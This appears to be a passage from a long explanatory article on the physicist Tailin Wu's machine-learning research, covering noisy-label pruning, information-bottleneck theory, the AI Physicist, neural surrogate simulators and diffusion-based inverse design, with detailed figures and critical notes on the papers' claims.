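# Tailin Wu: from physics to AI for scientific simulation and discovery

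## From physics experiments to machine learning, 2012 to 2019

Tailin Wu (吴泰霖, born 1989) is a Chinese physicist who works on machine learning for science. According to Westlake University's *Tailin Wu, Ph.D*, he earned two physics degrees, a bachelor's from Peking University in 2012 and a PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019. He was a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Stanford from 2020 to 2023. Since the summer of 2023 he has been an assistant professor at Westlake University in Hangzhou, where he runs the AI for Scientific Simulation and Discovery Lab.

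A few terms recur throughout his work. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training aims to reduce the loss function, which usually measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A numerical simulation computes how a physical system changes by dividing space into cells and time into short steps. The rule for each step often comes from a partial differential equation (PDE), which describes how a quantity such as pressure changes over space and time.

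In an interview with the technology outlet DeepTech, published by NetEase as *吴泰霖* (2026), Wu gave global weather forecasting as an example of a slow simulation, since a forecast may need a hundred million grid cells or more. Simulating fluids and plasmas can require equally large grids and thousands of steps, so one run can occupy a supercomputer for hours to weeks. Much of Wu's later career went into building surrogate models, which are neural networks trained to imitate a slow numerical simulation and give its results faster.

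The earliest paper in Wu's Westlake publication list, written with Guangwei Si, Qi Ouyang and Yuhai Tu, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in July 2012. It models chemotaxis in *E. coli*, the way these bacteria swim toward some chemicals and away from others.

### The switch of 2016

Wu spent more than three years at MIT on quantum computing experiments. Then the funding for his group's experiments suddenly stopped, he told DeepTech in 2026, and the students had to change either their research topic or their lab. He thought about it for a month. He knew experiments were not what he did best, and he had long been curious about the nature of intelligence, though he admits he had lacked the courage to act on it. This was in 2016, when AI was just taking off. He had watched the whole match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and says he had bet on AlphaGo to win.

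The information about the funding cut comes from this account, given ten years later. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information*, Wu (2020) thanks the physicist Isaac Chuang for supporting his move from quantum computing experiments to machine learning, but does not say why he moved.

Descriptions of Wu's supervisors differ, even within one interview, in which DeepTech introduces the physicist Max Tegmark as his doctoral supervisor and then asks why he chose Tegmark as associate supervisor (副导师). Wu's thesis indicates that Chuang was the main supervisor and Tegmark a second supervisor with full formal standing. Both certified it as "Thesis Supervisor", with Chuang listed first, and Wu calls Chuang his thesis advisor and Tegmark his co-advisor in the acknowledgements. Tegmark was at least as involved in the research, since by Wu's account he worked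 on four of the seven research chapters and Chuang worked on three.

Chuang also introduced Wu to Curtis Northcutt at MIT and Ian Fischer, a researcher at Google, and these introductions shaped Wu's next three years. Working with Northcutt gave Wu his start in machine learning. Wu began working with Fischer at the end of 2018, and Fischer hosted Wu's internship at Google in the summer of 2019.

### Rank pruning

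If some photos in a training set are wrongly labeled "dog" or "not dog", a classifier trained on them learns the mistakes too. Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017) proposed a method called rank pruning to address this in *Learning with Confident Examples*. It estimates how many labels are wrong without access to the correct ones, and removes the examples most likely to be mislabeled. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

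1. Train a classifier on the labels as they stand, and use it to give every photo a probability of carrying the label "dog". Each probability comes from a copy of the classifier that did not train on that photo, since otherwise the copy might simply have memorized the label.
2. Take the average probability among photos labelled "dog". Any photo at or above this average counts as a confident dog, whatever its label. The average among photos labelled "not dog" is the cut-off for confident non-dogs, which lie at or below it.
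3. Count. Among the confident dogs, the share labelled "not dog" estimates how often the labeller misses a dog. Among the confident non-dogs, the share labelled "dog" estimates the opposite error.
4. Convert these two rates into a number of wrong labels in each pile. If the arithmetic gives 300 wrong labels among the photos labelled "dog", remove the 300 with the lowest probabilities. From the "not dog" pile, remove the ones with the highest.
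5. Retrain on the rest, with extra weight on each class to make up for the examples it lost.

The pruning step uses only the order of the probabilities, so a badly calibrated classifier can still prune the right photos if it ranks them correctly. Northcutt and colleagues proved that if every true dog ranks above every true non-dog, and the estimated error rates are exact, then with unlimited data the retrained classifier has the same expected loss as one trained on correct labels. The proof also assumes that mistakes depend only on the class, so that a blurry dog is no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one, but real labellers probably break that assumption often.

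In one synthetic test, the authors flipped 40% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones. The method estimated 42% and 11%, and the retrained classifier reached 94.16% accuracy, the same as a classifier trained on the true labels. Training on the corrupted labels gave 78.83%. The slight overestimate is typical. When the classes overlap or the classifier errs, the estimates can be too high but, given enough data, never too low.

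A harder test was to tell one digit from all the others in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Half of the true positives carried the wrong label, and half of the positive labels were false. Rank pruning averaged an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misses and false alarms) of 0.976, compared with 0.989 for training on clean labels. The best competing method scored 0.962, even though it was given the true error rates, which rank pruning had to estimate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, a simple logistic regression classifier did poorly with every method. It was too weak to rank the photos, so pruning by rank couldn't help much. Rank pruning scored between 0.21 and 0.26, and it had no advantage in the noisiest setting.

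Northcutt and Wu are marked as equal contributors. According to Wu, Northcutt came up with the initial ideas and did the first experiments, and Wu contributed to the noise estimator (steps 2 and 3) and the theory. Northcutt later extended the method of counting confident examples from two classes to many, and this became the core of Cleanlab, an open-source package for finding mislabelled data. Wu's lab at Westlake University describes Cleanlab as "built on top of" rank pruning.

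### The information bottleneck

The work with Fischer concerned how much of its input a model should keep. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is a training objective that keeps the information in the input that helps predict the answer and discards the rest. Call the input X, the answer Y, and the model's internal representation of the input Z. Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training then looks for the Z that minimises

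I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The first term penalizes each bit that Z retains about the input, and the second, weighted by β, rewards each bit it retains about the answer.

If β is too low, the model learns nothing. Z is computed from X alone, so it can't hold more information about Y than about X. When β is 1 or less, the reward for information about Y therefore can't exceed the penalty for information about X, and the best Z is a constant. Noisy labels raise the β needed for learning, because each bit about the input then provides only a fraction of a bit about the label. If Z can capture at most 0.36 bits about the label per bit about the input, β has to exceed 1/0.36 before the model learns anything. Below that value, a model that ignores the input has found the true optimum. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) proved that each dataset has a single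 threshold, β₀, and that data learnable at one value of β remain learnable at every larger one.

They also derived a formula for labels that flip at random, at a rate that depends only on the true class. If the true classes don't overlap, learning is possible whenever some true class y* satisfies

β > [1/p(y*) − 1] / [Σ p(y|y*)²/p(y) − 1]

where the sum runs over the observed labels y. Take two equally common classes and flip a fifth of the labels. The top of the fraction is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The bottom is (0.8² + 0.2²)/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. The threshold is therefore 1/0.36, or about 2.78. For any flip rate ρ the bottom works out to (1 − 2ρ)², so the same answer comes from 1/(1 − 0.4)².

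To check this, Wu and colleagues generated two well-separated clouds of points, flipped labels at various rates, and trained models across a range of β to find the value at which learning began. At a flip rate of 0.2, learning began at β = 2.74.

| Flip rate | Threshold from the formula | Threshold observed | Threshold estimated from the noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
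| 0.10 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 0.20 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 0.30 | 6.25 | 6.34 | 6.03 |
| 0.40 | 25.00 | 24.66 | 20.36 |
| 0.48 | 625.00 | 599.45 | 293.90 |

The last column matters most in practice because the flip rate of a real dataset isn't known in advance. Its values are estimated by training an ordinary classifier on the noisy labels and calculating the threshold from its predictions. The estimates are good up to a flip rate of about 0.3. At 0.48, the estimate is less than half the observed value, so anyone who relied on it would set β too low and the model would learn nothing.

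The formula fit real images less well. With the MNIST digits 0 and 1, again with a fifth of the labels flipped, the network learned nothing until β passed 3.25. The formula gives an upper limit on this threshold when the classes don't overlap, and handwritten 0s are rarely mistaken for 1s, so label noise alone doesn't explain the higher threshold. The network's size is a more likely cause, because Wu and colleagues found that networks with 128 units per hidden layer started learning at a higher β than networks with 512. If a network is too small to separate two classes, the effect is much the same as if the classes overlapped.

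On CIFAR-10, with an average of 20% of labels wrong, the predicted threshold was 1.0483 and the observed one 1.048. However, the observed threshold was the point at which a trained model forgets everything. Trained from scratch, the network did not start learning until β exceeded 2.5, so the researchers started every model at β = 100 and lowered the value.

The threshold is much lower here than in the two-class case because the wrong labels mostly swap look-alikes, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks, so even a wrong label carries a good deal of information about the picture. More generally, the easiest part of the data determines the threshold. Wu and colleagues call this part the conspicuous subset, a large group of typical examples with confident labels that are rare elsewhere. In the full MNIST set, it consists mostly of the 1s.

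### Jumps above the threshold

As β rises past β₀, accuracy increases in jumps rather than smoothly. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) took the physics term for a sudden change of state and defined it precisely for this setting. At a phase transition, the previously optimal representation changes from a minimum of the objective to a saddle point. A small change in the right direction then lowers the objective, and the model moves to a new solution, typically one that distinguishes a class it had been grouping with others.

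By their condition, a transition comes when the strongest correlation between input and answer that the representation does not yet capture, including nonlinear correlations, equals 1/√β. The two-class example is a special case. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the correlation between true and observed labels is 0.6, which again puts the transition at β = 1/0.6², or about 2.78. Each later transition picks up a weaker correlation than the last, so the representation learns classes with cleaner labels first. Wu and Fischer conjecture that there are never more transitions than the number of classes minus one.

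They tested this on four MNIST digits with different amounts of label noise. Their algorithm found three transitions, and the model learned the digits in order of increasing noise, as predicted. Two of the three predicted points closely matched where the model began to learn a new digit, but it learned the noisiest digit earlier than predicted. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm predicted nine transitions for ten classes. These matched most of the obvious early jumps but seemed to miss some later ones. Wu and Fischer suspect that the training method is responsible, because it can only minimise an approximation to the true objective for continuous data like images.

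### The thesis

Wu submitted his thesis on 27 November 2019, and the degree carries the date February 2020. Its subtitle is "the tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity in machine learning", and the common thread is a loss with two terms:

L = (prediction loss) + β · (complexity)

In the information bottleneck, β multiplies the prediction term instead, so a large β favours accuracy there and simplicity here. Wu finds the same pattern in several of his projects. The AI Physicist, a program that learns small physical theories from data, adds the bits needed to write down a theory to the bits needed to record its errors. A method for finding causes in time series, developed mainly during his internship at the chipmaker NVIDIA, penalises each bit of information taken from a candidate cause.

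He calls the trade-off "universal" and suggests that intelligence may be the ability to solve it in many different settings. This is more an outlook than a result. The theorems about phase transitions cover only one objective, the information bottleneck, and his list of examples doesn't include rank pruning, which appears in the thesis under robustness to noise.

Wu still held this idea in 2026, when he was asked whether AI understands the physical world or merely fits data. He told DeepTech that the two are ends of one spectrum and differ in how much they compress. He gave the example of Newton's law of gravitation, a single formula that describes the motion of hundreds of billions of stars.

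## The AI Physicist: learning small theories from data

The AI Physicist looks for short formulas that each account for a lot of data. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019) starts with two objections to fitting one large neural network to everything. If different parts of the data follow different rules, the network may do badly as soon as one of those rules changes. The network is also hard to interpret. Whether gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 or 1.99999314 hardly affects predictions, but a physicist wants to know that the power is 2.

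Their program instead learns several small theories, each needing to fit only part of the data. They point out that Galileo studied the swinging lamps in Pisa cathedral without also trying to predict the weather.

A theory here is a pair (f, c). The prediction function f predicts the next observation from the last few, and the classifier c scores whether f applies to those observations. In the statement "a ball that touches nothing falls with constant acceleration", "a ball that touches nothing" corresponds to c and "falls with constant acceleration" to f. When there are several theories, the program converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

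In most of the experiments, the input was a ball's last two positions and the output was its next position. Nobody told the program where one law stopped and another began, which is why the title includes the word "unsupervised". To find the laws, Wu and Tegmark combined four strategies from physics: divide-and-conquer, Occam's razor, unification and lifelong learning.

### Making theories specialise

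Divide-and-conquer depends on an unusual loss function, the generalised-mean loss. If ℓᵢ is the loss of theory i on one data point, and there are M theories, the combined loss on that point is

L = [(1/M) Σ ℓᵢ^γ]^(1/γ)

and the program adds this up over all points. With γ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so every theory has to fit every point. With a negative γ the smallest loss dominates. Wu and Tegmark used γ = −1, which makes L the harmonic mean.

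If two theories have losses of 0.01 and 1 on the same point, the reciprocals are 100 and 1, their average is 50.5, and the combined loss is 1/50.5, or about 0.02. It stays small despite the worse theory. The gradient with respect to each theory's loss is L²/(Mℓᵢ²), which is 1.96 for the better theory and 0.000196 for the worse one, a ratio of 10,000.

Training acts on prediction errors, though, and if the losses are squared errors, the harmonic loss gives the better theory a gradient 1,000 times larger with respect to those errors. Each theory therefore improves mostly on the points where it already does best. An ordinary average would instead give the worse theory a gradient ten times larger. Wu and Tegmark proved that the better theory gets the larger gradient for any negative γ and for most common loss functions.

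The classifiers train at the same time, learning to predict which theory has the smallest error at each point. After five rounds, each theory trains only on the points the classifiers assign to it. The program can also split off a new theory when an existing one fits too many of its points badly, and it deletes any theory that covers less than 0.5% of the data.

### Counting bits

Accurate theories can still be complicated. To keep them simple, the AI Physicist minimises description length, the number of bits needed to write down the theories together with their prediction errors. This is the two-term loss of Wu's thesis, except that both terms are in bits, so there is no weight β to set. Finding the true minimum is intractable, and Wu and Tegmark settled for rough formulas:

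- a natural number n costs log₂ n bits
- an integer m costs log₂(1 + |m|)
- a fraction m/n costs log₂[(1 + |m|)n]
- a real number r, at precision ε, costs ½ log₂[1 + (r/ε)²]

Suppose training produces the parameter 1.4999917. At a precision of ε = 2⁻¹⁴, r/ε is about 24,576, so the number takes about 14.6 bits to describe. The fraction 3/2 takes log₂(4 × 2) = 3 bits. The two numbers differ by 0.0000083, which is below the precision and adds only about 0.01 bits.

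The program finds such candidates by writing the parameter as a continued fraction and cutting it off after each term, which here gives 1 and then 3/2. It replaces the parameter with the fraction, refits the other parameters and recounts all the bits, including those for the prediction errors. It keeps the fraction if the total has fallen. Wu and Tegmark call this "snapping".

The formula for real numbers also serves as the training loss, with the prediction error in place of r. Halving an error lowers the loss by about one bit whether the error is large or small, as long as it is well above ε. The loss therefore gives weight even to points that a theory already fits well, whereas squared error puts most of the weight on the worst points. Training from scratch with this loss is hard because it is nearly flat far from its minimum. The program therefore starts with a very coarse ε of 10, where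 the loss behaves like squared error, and lowers ε as the predictions improve.

In one region of a simulated world, the trained network contained numbers such as −0.99999994 and 1.99999999 and cost 212.7 bits. Snapping reduced it to

x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882
y(t+2) = 2y(t+1) − y(t) − 0.007762

This takes 55.6 bits to describe, about 50 of them for the two constants at the end. The ball's displacement changes by the same amount at each time step, so its acceleration is constant. With time steps of 0.05, that acceleration is about 4.35 along x and −3.10 along y.

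### Unification and memory

Other worlds produced the same equations with different constants. The unification step groups formulas by description length, picks the most common structure in each group, and puts a parameter wherever the coefficients differ. Here it kept the 2s and the −1s and replaced the two constants with p₁ and p₂. Wu and Tegmark call the result a "gravity" master theory, though a uniform electric field would give the same equations.

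The AI Physicist's lifelong learning strategy is to store successful theories in a theory hub and reuse them in new worlds. Given data from a new world, the program tries every stored theory and takes the two that give the best prediction on the most points. It adds two new theories with random starting values and trains all four together.

### The simulated worlds

Wu and Tegmark simulated worlds in which a ball bounced around a square box, four units wide and divided into quadrants. The ball moved freely in some quadrants. In others it was subject to uniform gravity, a spring-like pull towards a line, or an electric and a magnetic field together. Each world provided 4,000 positions of the ball. The AI Physicist worked through 40 worlds in sequence, and then 40 more with varying amounts of data.

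The two baselines were a standard three-layer network with a similar number of parameters and a "newborn" AI Physicist whose theory hub was empty. The results use the best of ten random starts in each world and are medians, except for the count of solved worlds.

| | Standard network | Newborn | AI Physicist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-squared error | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
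| Points assigned to the right region | 67.56% | 100% | 100% |
| Worlds solved, out of 40 | 0 | 36 | 37 |
| Bits for the prediction functions | 11,338.7 | 198.9 | 198.9 |
| Passes through the data to reach an error of 0.01 | 95 | 83 | 15 |
| Mean-squared error with 10% of the data (second 40 worlds) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A world counted as solved only if the program recovered every integer and fraction in its equations exactly and every irrational number to within 10⁻⁴. Memory barely changed how many worlds the program solved. It mainly sped up learning, and it helped when data were scarce. With a tenth of the data, the theory hub cut the error by a factor of more than 1,000, but with a twentieth, most of that advantage disappeared.

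Wu and Tegmark describe the AI Physicist's errors as about a billion times smaller than the standard network's, though by these medians the factor is closer to ten billion. These errors are squared, and taking square roots shows that the standard network typically missed by about 0.01 in a box four units wide, and the AI Physicist by about a ten-millionth. The standard network was therefore a decent predictor, and its real failing was that nobody could have read the laws of motion from its 11,000 bits.

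### How far the result reaches

These worlds suited the method because, away from walls and boundaries, all of the laws make the next position a linear function of the last two, and the AI Physicist used linear networks as its prediction functions. The standard network had to be nonlinear because it covered every quadrant at once.

Wu and Tegmark also excluded worlds in which two laws were nearly identical, or in which a non-integer parameter lay within 0.0015 of an integer and might have been rounded by mistake. The scores leave out points where the ball had just bounced or crossed a boundary, though a separate procedure can locate the boundaries afterwards. Errors near 10⁻¹⁴ were possible only because the simulated positions had no measurement noise. The program also received the ball's coordinates directly, whereas a real experiment might start from video.

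In a harder test, a charged double pendulum swung chaotically through two electric fields. Wu and Tegmark gave the newborn program larger, nonlinear networks and had it use two or three theories. It solved none of the seven versions exactly, and its prediction error was about the same as the standard network's. It did identify the two regions fairly well, with a median accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 76.9% for the standard network. Large networks weaken both main strategies because one network can fit both regions at once and has few coefficients that can be snapped to simple values.

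Wu and Tegmark call their goal "quite limited" and far from what human physicists do. They also grant that a standard network could easily have made the forecasts if someone had labelled the regions in advance. But they claim more broadly that the approach is fully general and not designed for these particular problems. That is fair for their definition of a theory, but less so for the version they tested on the ball, which used linear functions and allowed at most four theories in worlds with at most four laws.

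### AI Feynman 2.0 and noisy data

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) next addressed noise in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. The program trains a neural network on the table and examines how its output changes with each input to look for ways to break the unknown formula into simpler pieces. For example, if two variables matter only through their product, the program replaces them with a single variable. It then solves the pieces by fitting polynomials or trying formulas in order of length.

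The program keeps every formula for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. It found four such formulas from data on kinetic energy, including the classical mv²/2 and Einstein's exact formula. A scientist can then choose between an approximation and the full law.

Wu was the fifth of six authors. His clearest contributions are description length and parameter snapping, both carried over from the AI Physicist. The new program uses description length to measure both complexity and error. Measuring errors in bits makes it less sensitive to bad data, because the penalty for an outlier grows only with the logarithm of its size.

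In a test on 100 physics formulas, the original AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark, tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻² on 39 formulas and less noise on the rest. The new version recovered 73 of the formulas with noise of 10⁻¹. It still needed the right variables in the table, and Udrescu and colleagues describe finding them in raw data as a separate problem.

They wrote that the greatest risk was the work succeeding, because progress in this field and in automatic programming could hasten artificial general intelligence before people can manage it safely. But they also thought that powerful AI would probably be safer if people understood how it worked.

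### Equation discovery in 2026

Recovering a formula from a fixed table is still hard. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) tested five symbolic regression programs, not including AI Feynman, on 1,000 secret formulas. The best, PySR, recovered 29%. Another recovered 5% and the other three essentially none, though all of them ran on default settings. On a set of known physics formulas, PySR was almost perfect on those with one to three operations and close to zero on those with more than 13. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how these programs search. Most are guided by how well a formula fits the data, and a formula can fit well without resembling the true one.

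AI agents that choose their own calculations have gone further on at least one problem, which resembles the AI Physicist's. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) asked language-model agents for a formula for the strength of interactions between waves on deep water. Existing code computes the exact answer for any allowed set of frequencies. The formula is a different polynomial in each region of frequencies, much as each quadrant of the box had its own law.

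Of 18 runs with a single agent, 15 found a correct formula for at least one region, but only four found the complete formula. All four had received a hint that different polynomials apply in different regions. PySR and the other symbolic regression programs in the comparison failed.

Zhou and colleagues then had one agent direct two others and check their results. Without the hint, the three agents together found the complete formula in both attempts, though they used more computation than the single agents. On a harder version of the problem, they found a new formula for six interacting waves. That formula has passed 140 exact tests in 58 regions but has no proof yet.

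Most of the single agents got stuck on joining the regional formulas. The AI Physicist's unification step would not help, because it merges only formulas with the same structure and ignores the classifiers. In the wave problem, different terms apply in different regions, and the answer has to include the boundaries between them.

### Compression as understanding

In the 2026 interview on NetEase, Wu described scientific discovery as searching a huge space of theories for ones that describe many kinds of data in a unified way. He thinks AI can make that search smarter. He sees a spectrum from fitting data, with models that each match local features, to understanding the world, with laws compressed into very few parameters.

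Wu now thinks a model provides "operational understanding" (可操作的理解) if it compresses a complex system well enough to predict and control it. A formula that people can read may come later. In 2019, he and Tegmark had a stricter standard and wanted theories to be completely intelligible.

The shortest description depends on the symbols available, and a short formula can be wrong. For one orbital of the hydrogen atom, the probability of finding the electron at angle θ varies as cos²θ, but AI Feynman 2.0 chose cos(cos θ). After rescaling, the two differ by at most about 0.02, and the estimated probabilities were not precise enough to tell them apart. By the program's counting rule, the wrong formula takes 3 bits and the right one about 7.9. Adding a squaring operation to the available symbols would shorten the right one to about 4.8 bits.

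The difference matters for understanding because cos²θ is the square of a term in the electron's wave function, so a physicist can trace it back to quantum mechanics, while cos(cos θ) has no such connection. Wu could reply that more precise data would favour the right formula, and that quantum mechanics would easily give the shortest description if the program had to compress all the orbitals together. That seems right for hydrogen. But for a plasma or an oil reservoir, researchers may have only noisy measurements of that one system, and a compact model that predicts them well could still, like cos(cos θ), fail to reveal the underlying physics.

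## Simulating and designing physical systems at Stanford and Westlake, from 2020

From 2020 to 2023, Wu was a postdoc in the Stanford group of Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist best known for machine learning on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Leskovec co-wrote most of Wu's papers from these years. Takashi Maruyama, a researcher at the Japanese company NEC, worked on several of the simulation papers. The plasma physicist Frederico Fiuza worked on a model that, according to Westlake University, sped up laser-plasma simulation eightfold.

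Wu's first paper with Leskovec, *Graph Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2020), applied the information bottleneck to graphs. A graph neural network makes predictions from each node's features and the connections between nodes, so an attacker can mislead it by tampering with either. The team trained networks to discard unhelpful information about both, which improved results under attack by up to 31%.

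*ZeroC* (2022), by Wu, Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, used energy functions, which later became central to Wu's design work. An energy function is a network that outputs a low number for inputs that fit a pattern and a high number for inputs that don't. ZeroC has an energy function for each simple visual concept and each relation between concepts, and combines them to recognise new concepts. For example, it recognises the letter F without training on any Fs. The tests used a simple grid world, not photographs.

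### LE-PDE: simulating in a compressed space

In 2022, surrogate models usually updated every grid cell at every time step, as conventional solvers do. But a few large patterns dominate many flows, so a short list of numbers may describe the whole state well enough. In *Learning to Accelerate Partial Differential Equations via Latent Global Evolution*, Wu, Maruyama and Leskovec (2022) used this idea to build LE-PDE, a surrogate that does most of its computation in a latent space, where such a list represents each state.

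1. An encoder network compresses the state of the whole grid into a latent vector of 64 to 256 numbers.
2. A second encoder handles whatever stays fixed during the run, such as the position of the walls. If this is only a number or two, the program can skip the encoder and use the numbers directly.
3. A small network reads both vectors and outputs a change, which the program adds to the first vector. This moves the simulation forward in time, and the program repeats it as often as necessary.
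4. A decoder turns the vector back into a full grid, but only at the times the user wants to see.

The amount of computation in step 3 depends on the length of the vector, not the number of cells. The drawback is that the encoder and decoder work only on the grid size they were trained for.

The training loss has three parts. The first compares the decoded predictions with the true states several steps ahead. The second measures how much a state changes when it is encoded and then decoded. The third measures the difference between the vector LE-PDE reaches by stepping forward and the one it gets by encoding the true later state. On a one-dimensional test, leaving out the third part raised the error from 1.13 to 6.39, more than leaving out either of the others did.

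The paper's abstract gives a speedup of "up to 15×", but the factor depends heavily on the comparison:

| Test | Compared with | Without decoding every step | Decoding every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional equations | MP-PDE, another surrogate | up to 15× | over 4× |
| Two-dimensional flow | FNO-2D, another surrogate | 9.3× | 2.9× |
| Three-dimensional flow, 4.19 million cells | PhiFlow, a conventional solver | 840× | not reported |

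The 15× speedup is therefore over another neural network, MP-PDE. MP-PDE took 90 milliseconds to predict 200 steps, while LE-PDE took 6, or 19 if it decoded every step. LE-PDE was more accurate than MP-PDE in seven of nine tests.

In two dimensions, LE-PDE was less accurate in all four tests than FNO-2D, a version of the Fourier neural operator, which is a widely used type of surrogate. Another version of the operator, which outputs all the time steps at once, needed 24 milliseconds, half as long as LE-PDE with full decoding.

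The 840× speedup comes from an appendix, which reports that PhiFlow took 70.8 seconds and LE-PDE took 0.084 seconds on the same graphics processor. Wu and his co-authors describe the predicted flow as qualitatively reasonable. They trained LE-PDE on only five simulations and tested it on two more, both with a Reynolds number (a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence) inside the narrow training range of 55.5 to 58.6.

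### Simulating oil reservoirs

Leskovec's group also worked with engineers at Saudi Aramco on the flow of oil and water through rock. Companies simulate this to decide where to drill wells. In *Learning Large-scale Subsurface Simulations with a Hybrid Graph Network Simulator*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2022) used one network for pressure and another for fluid flow, because pressure evens out across a reservoir much faster than the fluids move.

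A graph neural network predicts the movement of oil and water. Each cell is a node with edges to its six neighbours, and each edge carries a number for how easily fluid passes between the two cells. A fault that blocks the flow can be represented by a missing edge. A second network, a 3D U-Net, predicts the pressure by processing the grid at several scales. The full grid was too large for a GPU's memory during training, so the researchers trained on overlapping cubes of it and ignored errors near the artificial boundaries of each cube.

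They tested the simulator on a standard industry model with 1.1 million cells, using well positions and rock properties that weren't in the training data. After 20 simulated months, the average error was 97 psi in pressure and 0.66 barrels of water per cell. They considered errors of 100 psi and 1 barrel acceptable. Assuming no change would have given errors of 296 psi and 1.54 barrels.

The simulator took 20.7 seconds on one GPU for the 20-month run. The standard solver took 46 to 370 seconds on eight ordinary processors, depending on the number of wells, so the simulator was 2 to 18 times faster. The abstract gives the upper figure, and the conclusion's "50% speedup" presumably refers to the lower one.

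The 2022 paper doesn't establish the later press claim that Saudi Aramco uses the simulator on ten million cells. Three of its authors worked at Aramco, but its account of the deployment names no company. It is also inconsistent about whether the deployment was complete. One passage says the team was "finishing up deploying" the simulator, while another describes it as deployed. The paper mentions grids of ten million cells, for example as a size beyond which the authors expected larger gains, but all its results are for 1.1 million cells.

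### Why optimised designs can fail

A fast surrogate is especially useful for inverse design, which means finding the shape or starting state that makes a physical system behave as wanted, because the search may need thousands of simulations. LE-PDE can also shorten the search, because the chain rule gives the gradient of the design goal through all the latent steps, which indicates how to change the input.

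Wu, Maruyama and Leskovec tried this on smoke flowing through a box with one inlet and two outlets. They aimed to place the openings so that 30% of the smoke left through the lower outlet. Moving a hard-edged wall by a fraction of a cell changes nothing on the grid and gives no gradient, so they started with blurred edges and sharpened them during the search. They then ran the finished designs in PhiFlow.

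LE-PDE's designs missed the target by 0.035 on average, almost exactly as it had predicted. FNO-2D predicted that its designs would miss by only 0.004, but they missed by 0.124 in PhiFlow because the optimiser had found openings that worked only in the FNO-2D surrogate.

Surrogates in general are accurate near their training examples but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Some of their errors give poor designs excellent predicted scores, and an optimiser searching for the best score tends to select those designs. An ordinary surrogate also does not indicate when a design is unlike its training data.

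Wu moved to Westlake in the summer of 2023, and one of the first papers from his new lab addressed this problem. Wu, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generative Inverse Design*, replaced the surrogate with a diffusion model, a generative model that produces samples by removing noise step by step. They trained it on designs together with the physical trajectories that followed from them. Such a model implicitly learns an energy E, which is low when a design and a trajectory fit together and resemble the training data. The method then minimises

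E(trajectory, design) + λ · J(trajectory, design)

where J is the design goal (lower is better) and λ sets its weight. If z contains the design and the whole trajectory, each step of the search is

z ← z − η [ε(z) + λ∇J(z)] + noise

Here η is the step size and ε(z) is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in z, which serves as the gradient of E. The search starts from pure noise. At each step, the first term moves z towards plausible physics and the second towards a better score. A design unlike the training data is now penalised even if it scores well, though a large enough λ, the weight on the goal, would override the penalty.

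### Combining models

Staying close to the training data would normally rule out designs more complex than the examples, but the method allows them by adding up energies. To handle four balls with a model trained on two, it applies the model to each of the six pairs and sums the results. For longer trajectories, it also sums over overlapping stretches of time, so eight balls, which make 28 pairs, require 84 energies over 44 steps.

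The researchers tested this with balls of radius 0.1 bouncing in a box one unit wide. The task was to choose starting positions and velocities so that the balls ended as close as possible to the centre. All the methods trained on two balls over 24 steps, and a true simulator scored the designs.

| Balls and steps | Final distance from centre | Best competing method | Prediction error | Best competing method |
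| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 balls, 24 steps | 0.203 | 0.295 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| 4 balls, 44 steps | 0.225 | 0.293 | 0.032 | 0.157 |
| 8 balls, 24 steps | 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.159 |
| 8 balls, 44 steps | 0.321 | 0.330 | 0.092 | 0.215 |

The method clearly works with four balls. With eight it is still the best of the methods compared, but its designs are hardly useful. A ball placed at random in this box would be about 0.31 from the centre on average, so if the score is an average over the balls, the eight-ball designs did no better than chance.

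Adding up the energies of pairs probably contributes to this. If ball 1 hits ball 3, ball 1 suddenly changes direction. The two-ball model for balls 1 and 2 doesn't include ball 3, so it assigns a high energy to this seemingly uncaused turn. With more balls, correct trajectories incur this penalty more often.

Extending only the time gave mixed results. With two balls over 54 steps, the predictions were as accurate as the best surrogate's, but the surrogate's designs ended closer to the centre, at 0.129 compared with 0.165.

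The other main test was the design of airfoils (wing cross-sections) in a two-dimensional flow. The model trained on flow around single shapes and then had to design one airfoil or two together. Its designs had an average lift-to-drag ratio of 2.18 for one airfoil and 1.42 for two, compared with 1.43 and 1.09 for the best competitors. The claim of better designs is based on this ratio, which none of the methods directly optimised. They all minimised drag minus lift, and other methods did better on that measure in both cases.

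In one design, the second airfoil followed the first, much as migrating birds do. Together they had 53.6% less drag than the same airfoils flying separately. The training data contained no pairs, so the arrangement came from combining the models.

### Control over time

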